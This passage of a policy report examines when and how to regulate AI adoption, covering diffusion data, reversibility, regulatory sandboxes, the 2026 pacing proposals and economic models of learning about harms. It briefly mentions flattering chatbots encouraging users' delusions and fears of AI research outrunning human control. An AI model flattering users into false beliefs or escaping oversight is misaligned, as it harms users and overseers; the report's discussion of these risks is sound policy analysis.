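The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of this argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish between inventing a new AI method, developing products that use it, and adopting those products. Each stage, they argue, has its own speed limits, and a better model does not remove the limits on product development and adoption.

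Adoption is particularly slow where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see how much harm the delay does.

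Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society has many chances to intervene, because people suffer harm when somebody uses a model, not when a company trains it. Employers, courts, professional bodies and regulators can therefore all affect the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to remain true even if AI's abilities improve very quickly. They do not claim that people can foresee AI's effects. They admit that AI companions and the delusions that flattering chatbots can encourage surprised most observers, while the predicted wave of election manipulation did not arrive. For this reason, they want institutions that can respond quickly to surprises.

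They call this capacity resilience, and they prefer it to restricting which models companies may build or release. Their update *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) compares AI with nuclear weapons. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because building them requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. Like Toner, they think restrictions provide only a short delay, and that governments would need increasingly intrusive powers to extend it.

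The main evidence for this view comes from computer security. When malicious programs began to spread over the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and distributed fixes faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Tools that can find software flaws far faster than people were freely available for years, and defenders made better use of them than attackers because defenders had fuller access to their own systems.

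The US government tried to restrict encryption software. It controlled exports, proposed giving the authorities a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about early restrictions, though it also suggests that bad early rules can be reversed.

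In their update, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow diffusion provides limited safety, because an attacker does not need to reorganise a company or wait for a regulator before using a new model. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. An open-weight model matched Mythos Preview after about five months, which gave hospitals and water companies little time to rebuild their security.

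Resilience also requires governments to pass laws, find money and coordinate many organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor say the US government is bad at this and has done little so far. They argue, reasonably, that it should improve. Until it does, their approach has its own control problem, because the defences have to be in place before an attack.

The two authors are less opposed to regulation than Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, suggests. Jotwell takes their argument to mean that laws to prevent AI catastrophes would be premature, but they list transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for outside safety researchers as measures that people on both sides of the debate support.

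### How fast AI is spreading

The claim that AI diffuses slowly is controversial. Anthropic (2025), which has an interest in the answer, calls the speed of adoption unprecedented and says the internet took about five years to reach a level of use that AI reached in two. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Their guide reports that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day.

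The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to transform the world soon, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may be slow to buy an AI system, but doctors can consult ChatGPT without asking the hospital. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Much of the gap probably comes from whom the researchers asked and how they phrased the question.

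Surveys from 2026 show that individuals have taken up AI quickly and are using it more often. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, 60.8 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August, and it reached the same level of use at work in a third of the time personal computers took. The share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March to 19 per cent in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*.

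Use at work has grown less steadily. The Harvard tracker found that 40.5 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in August. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, reports that the same survey found 40.7 per cent in November 2025 and 45.2 per cent in May. The August fall may be noise or the effect of summer holidays, but there is no sign of a surge. Workers spent 5.3 per cent of all working hours using AI in August. If those who used it worked average hours, they used it for about 13 per cent of their time, or about five hours in a 40-hour week. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow" because AI has reached many occupations but fewer than half the workers in most of them use it.

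Estimates of AI use by companies vary widely. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September, but the data cover only customers of the payments company Ramp. The US Census Bureau surveys a much broader sample and finds lower rates. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculates from the bureau's data that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by October, up from about 30 per cent in February. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the rate was between 21 and 24 per cent.

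None of these figures shows whether companies have reorganised their work around AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, the executives used it for only an hour and a half a week on average, and about nine in ten reported that it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the Census survey that Tabarrok (2026) discusses in *AI and Employment*, 95.7 per cent of American firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months.

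So far, Narayanan and Kapoor seem largely right about organisations and less so about individuals. But the surveys that found almost no effect on jobs ended by February 2026, before much of the growth in daily use and in large firms' adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also points out that weak economic effects are consistent with a "productivity J-curve", in which the time and money firms spend on reorganising can hide the gains at first, and productivity rises later. The executives in Yotzov's survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut jobs by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, which would still be a modest change.

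AI's abilities could also improve enough to remove some of the barriers. But Mythos Preview brought a leap in finding software flaws without a similar leap in use at work. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, since they think abilities can advance much faster than adoption. The AI Futures Project argues that broad adoption matters less than adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know their own tools well, so they could use AI to build better AI while most offices carry on as before. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself in this way.

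Slow adoption also delays the evidence, but it can give governments more time to act on it. Suppose that AI's effect on jobs becomes clear once 30 per cent of firms have reorganised around it, and that the change is too hard to reverse once 50 per cent have. If firms reorganise at a steady pace over five years, the government has one year to act. If they take 20 years, it has four, enough to pass a law that takes three years. But if the change becomes too hard to reverse at 30 per cent and the effect on jobs becomes clear only at 50 per cent, the evidence comes too late at either speed.

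## The case for keeping AI decisions reversible

Supporters of early rules and supporters of later control disagree about when governments should act. Collingridge advised decision-makers to expect mistakes whenever they act, and so to prefer steps that are easy to undo. A school system or bank that follows this advice does not need to know now whether AI will turn out well for it, but it must make sure it can still reverse its decisions about AI.

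Keeping AI decisions reversible requires two things, according to *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works on national control over AI. The first is "authoritative corrigibility", which means that evidence of a mistake reaches somebody with the power to order a correction. The second is "retained option value", which means that a workable alternative still exists when the order comes. A ministry may have the legal right to cancel a chatbot contract but no other way to answer the public's questions. Another may have a spare supplier but no official whose job is to read the complaints. Tran found that published national statistics on AI hardly measure either condition.

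### Collingridge's tests applied to AI

Collingridge tests a decision by asking what a remedy would cost, how long people would take to find and fix a mistake, and which other options they would still have.

A developer's choice with the most lasting consequences is whether to offer a model through its own servers or publish the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a developer hosting a model can monitor its use, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model entirely. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Mistakes also take longer to find because, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, nobody can centrally monitor a published model, and its spread is hard to track.

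Server access therefore does better than publishing the weights on cost and time. It also keeps more options open for the developer, which can still publish the weights later, but published weights leave customers less dependent on a few providers. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026). The decision was easy to reverse, but customers who had built products on those models could only wait for access to return.

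Some proposals try to keep the benefits of both open and closed models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* would let developers publish weaker models and keep only the most capable ones closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would tie openness to demonstrated safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes opening access in stages so that developers and defenders can watch what happens at each one. After the weights are released, the main remaining controls are with the platforms that distribute models and the companies that build on them, which can check who their customers are. Developers can also hide watermarks in the weights to help trace copies, though a determined user can defeat the watermarks.

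For a customer choosing between one supplier and several, the control cost is mostly the cost of switching suppliers. Tran writes that a public service changing cloud provider may have to rewrite its applications for a different interface, move large datasets, replace its login and monitoring systems, redo any fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a model to a task) and retrain its staff. Using two suppliers from the start means doing some of this work before anything goes wrong. It costs more and protects only against problems that the suppliers don't share.

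If every supplier fails, the last resort is people who can do the work without AI. The cost of keeping them depends on how quickly their skills fade, and the colonoscopy studies have produced conflicting results on that. An organisation has to keep these people either way, but if their skills fade within months, it also has to give them regular practice by having them do part of the work without AI, which is slower.

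A phased rollout keeps the old system running and limits the harm while people are still looking for mistakes. Fortune reports that OpenAI had to hold back part of its GPT-5.6 release and limit what different groups of users could access, because officials judged that the model's abilities resembled those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

### A benefits office buys an AI system

An example with invented numbers shows how these precautions compare. A benefits office decides 400,000 claims a year and employs 500 caseworkers, who cost $40 million a year. A supplier offers an AI system to do the same work for $8 million a year on a five-year contract. The system might have a fault that makes it wrongly reject 2% of claims, or 8,000 a year. If each wrongful rejection costs a family $5,000 in debts and missed rent, the harm is $40 million a year.

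Suppose the office hands over all its claims at once and dismisses the caseworkers. Nobody checks the decisions, so the office discovers the fault only after two years, through appeals and lawsuits. It then needs another 18 months and $30 million to hire and train new caseworkers. The loss is $170 million, which includes three and a half years of harm and the control cost.

The office could instead keep five caseworkers to decide 1,000 of the claims again by hand every quarter. They would find about 20 wrongful rejections in the first three months, but the office would still need 18 months to rebuild its staff. It could recover faster by keeping a second supplier's system connected, for $2 million a year, and switching to it within three months for $5 million. Or it could keep 100 more caseworkers in practice, for $8 million a year, and have them train new colleagues, so that recovery would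 take six months and cost $20 million.

Alternatively, it could give the system only a tenth of the claims for the first three months, pay the supplier only for those, and keep all its staff until the trial ends. It would forgo about $8 million in savings. If the fault showed up, the harm would be about $1 million, and cancelling the contract would cost another $1 million.

| Plan | Extra cost if the system works | Total loss if it is faulty |
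|---|---|---|
| Switch at once, no checks | $0 | $170 million |
| Switch at once, with checks | $2 million | $102 million |
| Checks and a second supplier | $12 million | $37 million |
| Checks and 100 caseworkers in practice | $42 million | $92 million |
| Checks and a three-month trial | $10 million | $12 million |

Checking is worth its cost if the chance of a fault is above about 3 per cent, and above about 8 per cent the trial is the cheapest plan. The trial is so cheap because the caseworkers are still in their jobs when the fault is found. But a trial reveals only faults present at the time. If the supplier replaces the model in the third year and the new one is faulty, the caseworkers will already have left. A second supplier is a sensible precaution against this if the chance of such a fault is above about 13 per cent, provided the rival's model does not have the same fault.

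An office saves money by keeping 100 caseworkers in practice only if a fault is at least 80 per cent likely, so most offices would probably let them go. The table doesn't cover the situation in which the caseworkers matter most, when all the available systems share a fault or a government has suspended those systems. Its figures also depend on somebody acting on the 20 wrongful rejections. If the five caseworkers report to a manager whose job depends on the savings, the office may have good evidence but still lack what Tran calls authoritative corrigibility.

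Croy's objection applies here too, because the office needs a rough idea of how likely and how harmful a fault would be. For the checks and the trial, though, a very rough idea is enough.

### Free experimentation up to a hard limit

Governments can offer companies something like the office's trial in a regulatory sandbox, where a product does not have to meet all the usual rules immediately. Regulators first used sandboxes for financial technology, and by 2020 more than 50 jurisdictions had some form of them, according to the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024). Their paper, *Robust Technology Regulation*, also gives a theoretical argument for sandboxes.

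In their model, a company develops a technology in irreversible steps and gradually learns whether it is beneficial or harmful. The company keeps what it learns to itself, and the regulator does not know how fast the company will learn, or whether it will learn anything. The company wants to go further than the regulator would like, for example because it does not pay for all the harm. The regulator can tax or subsidise each level of development, and wants the scheme with the best worst-case result across all the ways the company might learn.

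The best scheme charges the company a fixed fee to take part, adds no further tax while development continues, and sets a hard limit on how far development can go. The fee equals what the company would expect to gain by developing up to the limit without learning anything. Information can only improve the company's prospects, so it will still agree to pay.

If the regulator leaves the company alone below the limit, the company will still respond to bad news. The company favors the technology more than the regulator does, so any news bad enough to make it stop would make the regulator want to stop too. But a tax that rises along the way can make the company stop when the regulator would prefer it to continue.

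The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose that with each further step, the company gains 1 if the technology is good and loses 1 if it is harmful, while society gains 1 or loses 9. The company will carry on if it is more than 50 per cent sure the technology is good, but society should want to be more than 90 per cent sure. A company that is 70 per cent sure behaves just like one that is 95 per cent sure, so the regulator cannot tell them apart, and a hard limit stops both.

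A limit sacrifices some benefits when the technology is good. But Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under many schemes without one, such as a constant tax on each step, there is no bound on how badly things can go. The danger is greatest when harm comes as rare disasters, because every step without a disaster makes the company more confident. The regulator should adjust the limit as its own view of the danger changes, regardless of how confident the company seems. To do this well, it needs its own experts.

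The result supports sandboxes, but it doesn't show where a regulator should set the limit. To set it, the regulator needs a starting estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful and how bad the harm would be, so Croy's objection applies to the model too.

In a later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo add learning that comes with time, since some side effects take years to appear however many people use a product. The best scheme is then a speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. If bad news arrives next year, a company that went slowly this year has less to regret. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that this kind of speed limit is the only such scheme that a regulator would never later want to replace. But the proof covers only what the regulator will want to do, and Callander worries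 that the regulator will still want to enforce the limit but no longer have the political power to do so.

### Expiry dates, triggers and early powers

Governments can also make rules easier to undo. Normally, people who want to change a law have to win a vote, while people who like it as it is don't have to do anything. If a law expires unless the legislature renews it, the people who want to keep it have to win the vote instead. If the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act had included an expiry date, Congress would have had to reconsider whether to jail people for sharing passwords.

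An expiry date on a law helps whoever gains when the law lapses. If AI companies have become powerful by the time a safety rule comes up for renewal, they can end it by blocking the vote. A permission that expires instead puts the burden of proof on the company. If a hospital's licence to use a diagnostic system ends after two years, the supplier has to show that the system works to get it renewed. A government that fears entrenchment should therefore put expiry dates on permissions at least as readily as on restrictions.

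A capability trigger is a commitment to impose a restriction only if tests show that a model's ability has reached a set threshold. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar in November. Under their proposal, AI companies would accept shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

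Such a trigger is only as reliable as the test it relies on. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thinks disputed judgement calls are hard to avoid because the science of assessing AI risks is so immature. The group would rather cap the computing power companies may use for AI research, which is easier to measure than danger. It still wants governments to be able to block a dangerous model, since the alternative is to trust the companies to weigh the risks.

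Callander suggests deciding early who will regulate AI, even if nobody yet knows what the rules should be. A legislature could create an independent agency for AI before the industry becomes powerful. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. This makes it hard to pass a law that an industry opposes, but it also makes it hard for the industry to get an existing agency's powers removed. Callander asks how different American finance might look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s instead of afterwards.

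A cheaper version is to give the job to an existing agency. Many American agencies have overlapping responsibilities, so companies and activists can seek out the friendliest one, and a clear assignment would stop this. The industry might still win over whichever agency gets the job, and it matters whether lawyers, economists or engineers run it. Early assignment is attractive by Collingridge's tests because it costs little, prohibits nothing, and shortens the time between finding a mistake and correcting it.

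Callander's other option is to limit the kind of market power that turns into political power. A company needs money, jobs and public sympathy to be strong in politics, so a government could keep these apart, for example by separating the richest firms from those with many employees and a popular product. The industry could then grow without acting as a single lobby. Callander hopes that rival firms would also lobby against one another and so reveal what they know about the technology. But he and Li found that competition makes it harder to get information from companies, which is in tension with this hope. The two AI networks that opposed each other in the midterms also suggest that an industry can split politically without government help.

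### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that more than 1,200 people eventually signed. They feared that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress would then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" but that nobody yet had the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They were asking for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so in Collingridge's terms they wanted to keep an option open.

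Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was one of the signatories. He called for a slowdown in September and set out a plan for legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. His plan would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. It would also let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

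The most novel part of the proposal is that a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a model with significantly greater abilities before using it to improve later models. An agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent each AI model from building the next one without any human understanding what is going on. The wait would also make faults easier to correct. If a developer finds a hidden fault during the wait, it has one model to repair, but if the model has already helped to build its successor, the developer has to investigate both.

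Anthropic chose on its own to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

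The AI Futures Project has estimated how much these measures would slow AI development. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company maintained it throughout, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate.

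The training delay has so little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during it. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges. They also measure only the delay to AI's abilities, whereas Anthropic wanted the six weeks for work on security and alignment, which may be worth more than 2 or 3 days. Still, the delay gives schools and parliaments very little extra time to adapt.

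### Who pays for reversibility

All these precautions take money or time, so a competitor that skips them can charge less or move faster. The benefits office has no competitors, so it can decide for itself whether they are worthwhile. But a bank that keeps trained staff in reserve might lose customers to one that doesn't.

AI developers are under the most pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many of them see a need to slow down, but each would lose too much by doing so alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it by waiting six weeks.

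Amodei replies that good practice can also be a competitive advantage. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. This "Race to the Top" works best for the company in the lead, and Amodei admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this tradeoff is not worth making, because Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its precautions, and the precautions are not good enough.

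Another reply is to put the same burden on every company. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers behind AI safety laws called on all frontier developers to agree on a framework for pacing. But an agreement binds only those who sign it, and Amodei thinks only a law can ensure that everybody complies. VandeHei and Allen note that there were no new laws eleven weeks after the September essay.

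David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a big company is using regulation to keep out smaller ones. Sacks argues that the measures have fixed costs that a large developer with a single family of models can afford, but that would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right that fixed costs are a heavier burden on smaller companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.2 per cent of a company's revenue when that revenue is $10 billion and 40 per cent when it is $50 million.

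But Amodei's plan targets frontier models, so it would not cover most small custom models unless lawmakers defined "frontier" badly. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to be liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for either. The charge has more force for a start-up that hopes to build its own frontier model.

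American law cannot bind developers in China, who Amodei believes are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls on chips, and thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. The group expects the 60 to 90 day wait to cause a delay of two to five months, which would fit within that lead.

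## What economic models show about when to adopt

Delaying AI adoption is worthwhile only if people learn something while they wait, or if adopting it now would be irreversible. Much of the disagreement about timing concerns these two conditions. OpenAI thinks that people learn about AI's effects mainly by using it, and that developers can fix the problems they find. Callander agrees about how people learn but fears that the industry will block the fixes. Supporters of early rules think that tests and small trials can provide more of the evidence before wide release.

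Economists have built models in which they can change each of these assumptions separately to see which ones a conclusion depends on. The models are much simpler than the world, and their numbers are not forecasts.

### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, such as spreading disinformation or helping cyberattacks, which they call a "disaster". If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. For example, they suggest that chatbots might be impossible to remove from secondary schools even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

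In this model, society learns by waiting. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random moment, so each quiet year makes it less likely that one is coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if one is coming. The chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 quiet years and about 3 per cent after 40. The speed of learning doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this mainly for simplicity, but they also think people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

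A planner who wants the greatest total benefit should switch a sector to the new technology when

yearly gain from switching > yearly chance of a disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss if stuck.

At first the gain is small and the chance of a disaster is high, so the planner waits. As years pass without a disaster, the sectors with the least potential damage switch first and the most dangerous last. Adoption therefore starts slowly and usually speeds up later. If every sector switched at once and a disaster followed, many would be stuck with the new technology.

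In the example, half the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times what a sector produces. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

People should take longer to adopt a technology that improves faster, because faster improvement greatly increases the loss from permanent damage but adds little to the loss from a short delay. At the 4 per cent discount rate in the example, a loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6 per cent a year has a present value of about 71. If it grows by 3.8 per cent a year, its present value is 500. The lasting benefits of the technology grow in the same way, but a planner who waits a year gives up only one year of them.

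This effect takes time to appear. Under their formula, the faster technology should get its first users sooner, after about 9 years compared with 18, because it overtakes the old technology earlier. But by year 40, about 30 per cent of sectors should be using it, compared with 78 per cent for the slower one.

These long waits depend on strong assumptions. One is that the two technologies are equally good at the start, so nobody gives up much by waiting for the first few years. Another is that the damage is so large that society would rather do without the new technology than suffer that damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that when the damage in a sector is smaller than what the new technology produces there, faster improvement calls for faster adoption. But they add that if the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large justifies a longer wait.

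### Why a tax is not enough

Unregulated firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The standard remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the harm it does to others. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a separate tax for each sector would work, but the government would need to know the likely damage in every sector to set these taxes.

A single tax rate for the whole economy is simpler, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt AI. Suppose that a failure of AI in a hospital would seriously harm the hospital itself, while disinformation on a social media platform would damage democracy but do the platform little harm. The platform then has less reason to be cautious and will adopt AI first. A uniform tax delays both, but the platform still goes first, even though society would prefer it to go last.

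Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, and letting the other sectors choose whether to adopt it. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term usually means a supervised trial. They prove that, in their model, some version of this policy is always better than no regulation, and that combining it with a uniform tax is better still. The government still needs a rough idea of which sectors are most dangerous, but much less detail than it would need to set a tax for every sector.

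### Learning by using

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, questions the assumption that society can learn by waiting. If AI's effects on schools, jobs and public debate appear only in real use, people who wait learn nothing about them. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, also published by Economic Policy, argues that the case for a pause depends on learning during it.

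Gans's model, from a January 2024 draft, has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI, from x = 0 (not at all) to x = 1 (fully). Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. With probability μ, the technology is harmful, and full adoption then also causes damage d, which is greater than b. The planner values the second period at a fraction δ of the first.

If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out during the first period with probability x, so wider use makes discovery more likely. If no harm comes to light, the planner lowers the estimated chance of harm from μ to

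μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ].

For example, if the chance of harm is 35 per cent at the start and adoption is 0.5, seeing no harm lowers that chance to about 21 per cent. If adoption is 1, seeing no harm lowers it to zero, because any harm would certainly have appeared.

Gans compares this "learning by doing" with "lab learning", his name for the process in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. With lab learning, researchers discover a real harm with a fixed probability, however many people use the technology. He then asks whether the chance to learn is a reason to adopt more or less in the first period than if learning were impossible.

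| | Planner can reverse adoption | Planner cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Accelerate | Delay if optimistic, accelerate if pessimistic |
| Lab learning | No change | Delay if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

A planner is optimistic if, before learning anything, they expect the benefit to exceed the damage (b > μd). An optimistic planner would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, but when adoption is irreversible, the prospect of better information is a reason to hold back. A pessimistic planner would adopt nothing with nothing to learn, but may accept a small expected loss to find out whether the technology is safe.

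### A worked example

Suppose b is 1, d is 3, δ is 0.9 and μ is 0.35. The expected damage is 0.35 × 3 = 1.05, slightly more than the benefit, so the planner is mildly pessimistic. If nobody can learn anything, any adoption does more harm than good on average, so the best x is 0.

With learning by doing and reversible adoption, the planner stops if harm comes to light and adopts fully if it does not. The expected value is

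x(b − μd) + δ[(1 − μx)b − μ(1 − x)d].

The first part is the expected gain or loss in the first period, and the part in brackets covers the second. Harm comes to light with probability μx, in which case the planner stops and gains or loses nothing. Otherwise everybody adopts and gains b, but with probability μ(1 − x) the technology is harmful and nobody has noticed, which causes a loss of d.

With the numbers above, this comes to 0.58x − 0.045. The formula applies only when x is above about 0.07, because below that silence is too weak a sign of safety to justify full adoption. The value rises with x, so the planner should adopt fully at once, for an expected value of 0.535. Full adoption loses 0.05 on average in the first period, but by the second the planner knows for certain whether to continue.

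If adoption is irreversible, people who adopted in the first period are stuck when harm comes to light. This subtracts δμx²(d − b), because harm comes to light with probability μx and a share x of society then suffers a net loss of d − b. The value becomes 0.58x − 0.045 − 0.63x², which is highest when x is about 0.46. More adoption than this would make discovery likelier, but would leave too many people stuck with the harm. In general, the best level of partial adoption is

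x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)].

The plan is now worth 0.088, about a sixth of its value when adoption is reversible. Full adoption would lose 0.095, so it is worse than doing nothing.

The best level of adoption, x, also depends on the probability of harm, μ. If adoption is reversible, full adoption is best when μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), which is about 49 per cent here. If adoption is irreversible, the planner should adopt fully only when μ is below 21 per cent and partially when it is between 21 and 37.5 per cent. Above 37.5 per cent, the best x drops abruptly from about 0.4 to zero. At a 40 per cent chance of harm, for example, the planner should adopt fully if adoption is reversible and not at all if it is irreversible.

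These thresholds differ from those in Gans's draft, which contains some slips in the algebra. For reversible adoption, the draft has d − δb instead of d + δb, which would raise the threshold from 49 to 90 per cent. For irreversible adoption, it puts the upper limit at 42 per cent because it requires only that silence would justify going further, not that the whole plan is better than adopting nothing. The corrections don't change the pattern in his table, but they make one entry less important, because a pessimistic planner who cannot reverse adoption should accelerate only when the chance of harm is between 33 and 37.5 per cent.

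On the same numbers, laboratory testing matches the value of reversible adoption only if researchers have a 92 per cent chance of finding a real harm before anybody adopts the technology. To match irreversible adoption, they need only a 21 per cent chance. Laboratory testing is therefore a poor substitute for real use when people can turn back, but even a mediocre laboratory is better when they cannot.

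Better defences would also raise the best level of irreversible adoption. Reducing the damage from 3 to 2, for example with stronger computer security or support for people who lose their jobs, would raise it from 0.46 to about 0.98. Gans points out that defences also make learning by doing less valuable, because there is less harm to discover. This supports the case for adaptation, since a well-defended society needs to know less about what is coming.

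### When lock-in grows with use

Gans treats adoption as either fully reversible or fully irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a fixed chance that a sector cannot switch back. Neither model includes Collingridge's idea that reversing course gets harder as more people depend on a technology.

This report adds a simple extension to Gans's model, in which the chance of being unable to reverse adoption equals x. The planner then has a 90 per cent chance of being able to turn back at 10 per cent adoption and no chance at full adoption. The loss to subtract becomes δμx³(d − b) instead of δμx²(d − b), and the value is 0.58x − 0.045 − 0.63x³, which is highest when x is about 0.55.

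| Assumption | Best first-period adoption | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 0 |
| Learning by doing, reversible | 1 | 0.535 |
| Learning by doing, irreversible | 0.46 | 0.088 |
| Learning by doing, lock-in grows with use | 0.55 | 0.169 |

The best level of adoption is therefore only slightly higher than when nobody can turn back. The plan is worth nearly twice as much as in that case, but less than a third of what it would be worth if adoption were fully reversible. In this example at least, being able to abandon a technology easily at first is not very reassuring if it needs many users before anyone can learn from them.

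The extension does not explain why people become stuck. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models one possible reason. Workers gain skill by doing their jobs, and AI learns from records of what skilled workers did. Using AI makes a worker more productive now but may slow the growth of skill. It also makes the data worse for everyone. Individual workers have no reason to consider that harm, so they use AI too much. In Cai's calibrated model, a highly skilled group exists alongside a low-skilled one that depends completely on AI. A planner who took the damage to the data into account would use less AI but would not eliminate the low-skill trap.

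### Trials with a limited number of users

Gans assumes that the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to use. But a trial with a few thousand people may reveal much of what a release to millions would. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study such trials, which they call beta testing, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A developer or regulator lets a limited group use an AI system, then decides whether to release it to everybody.

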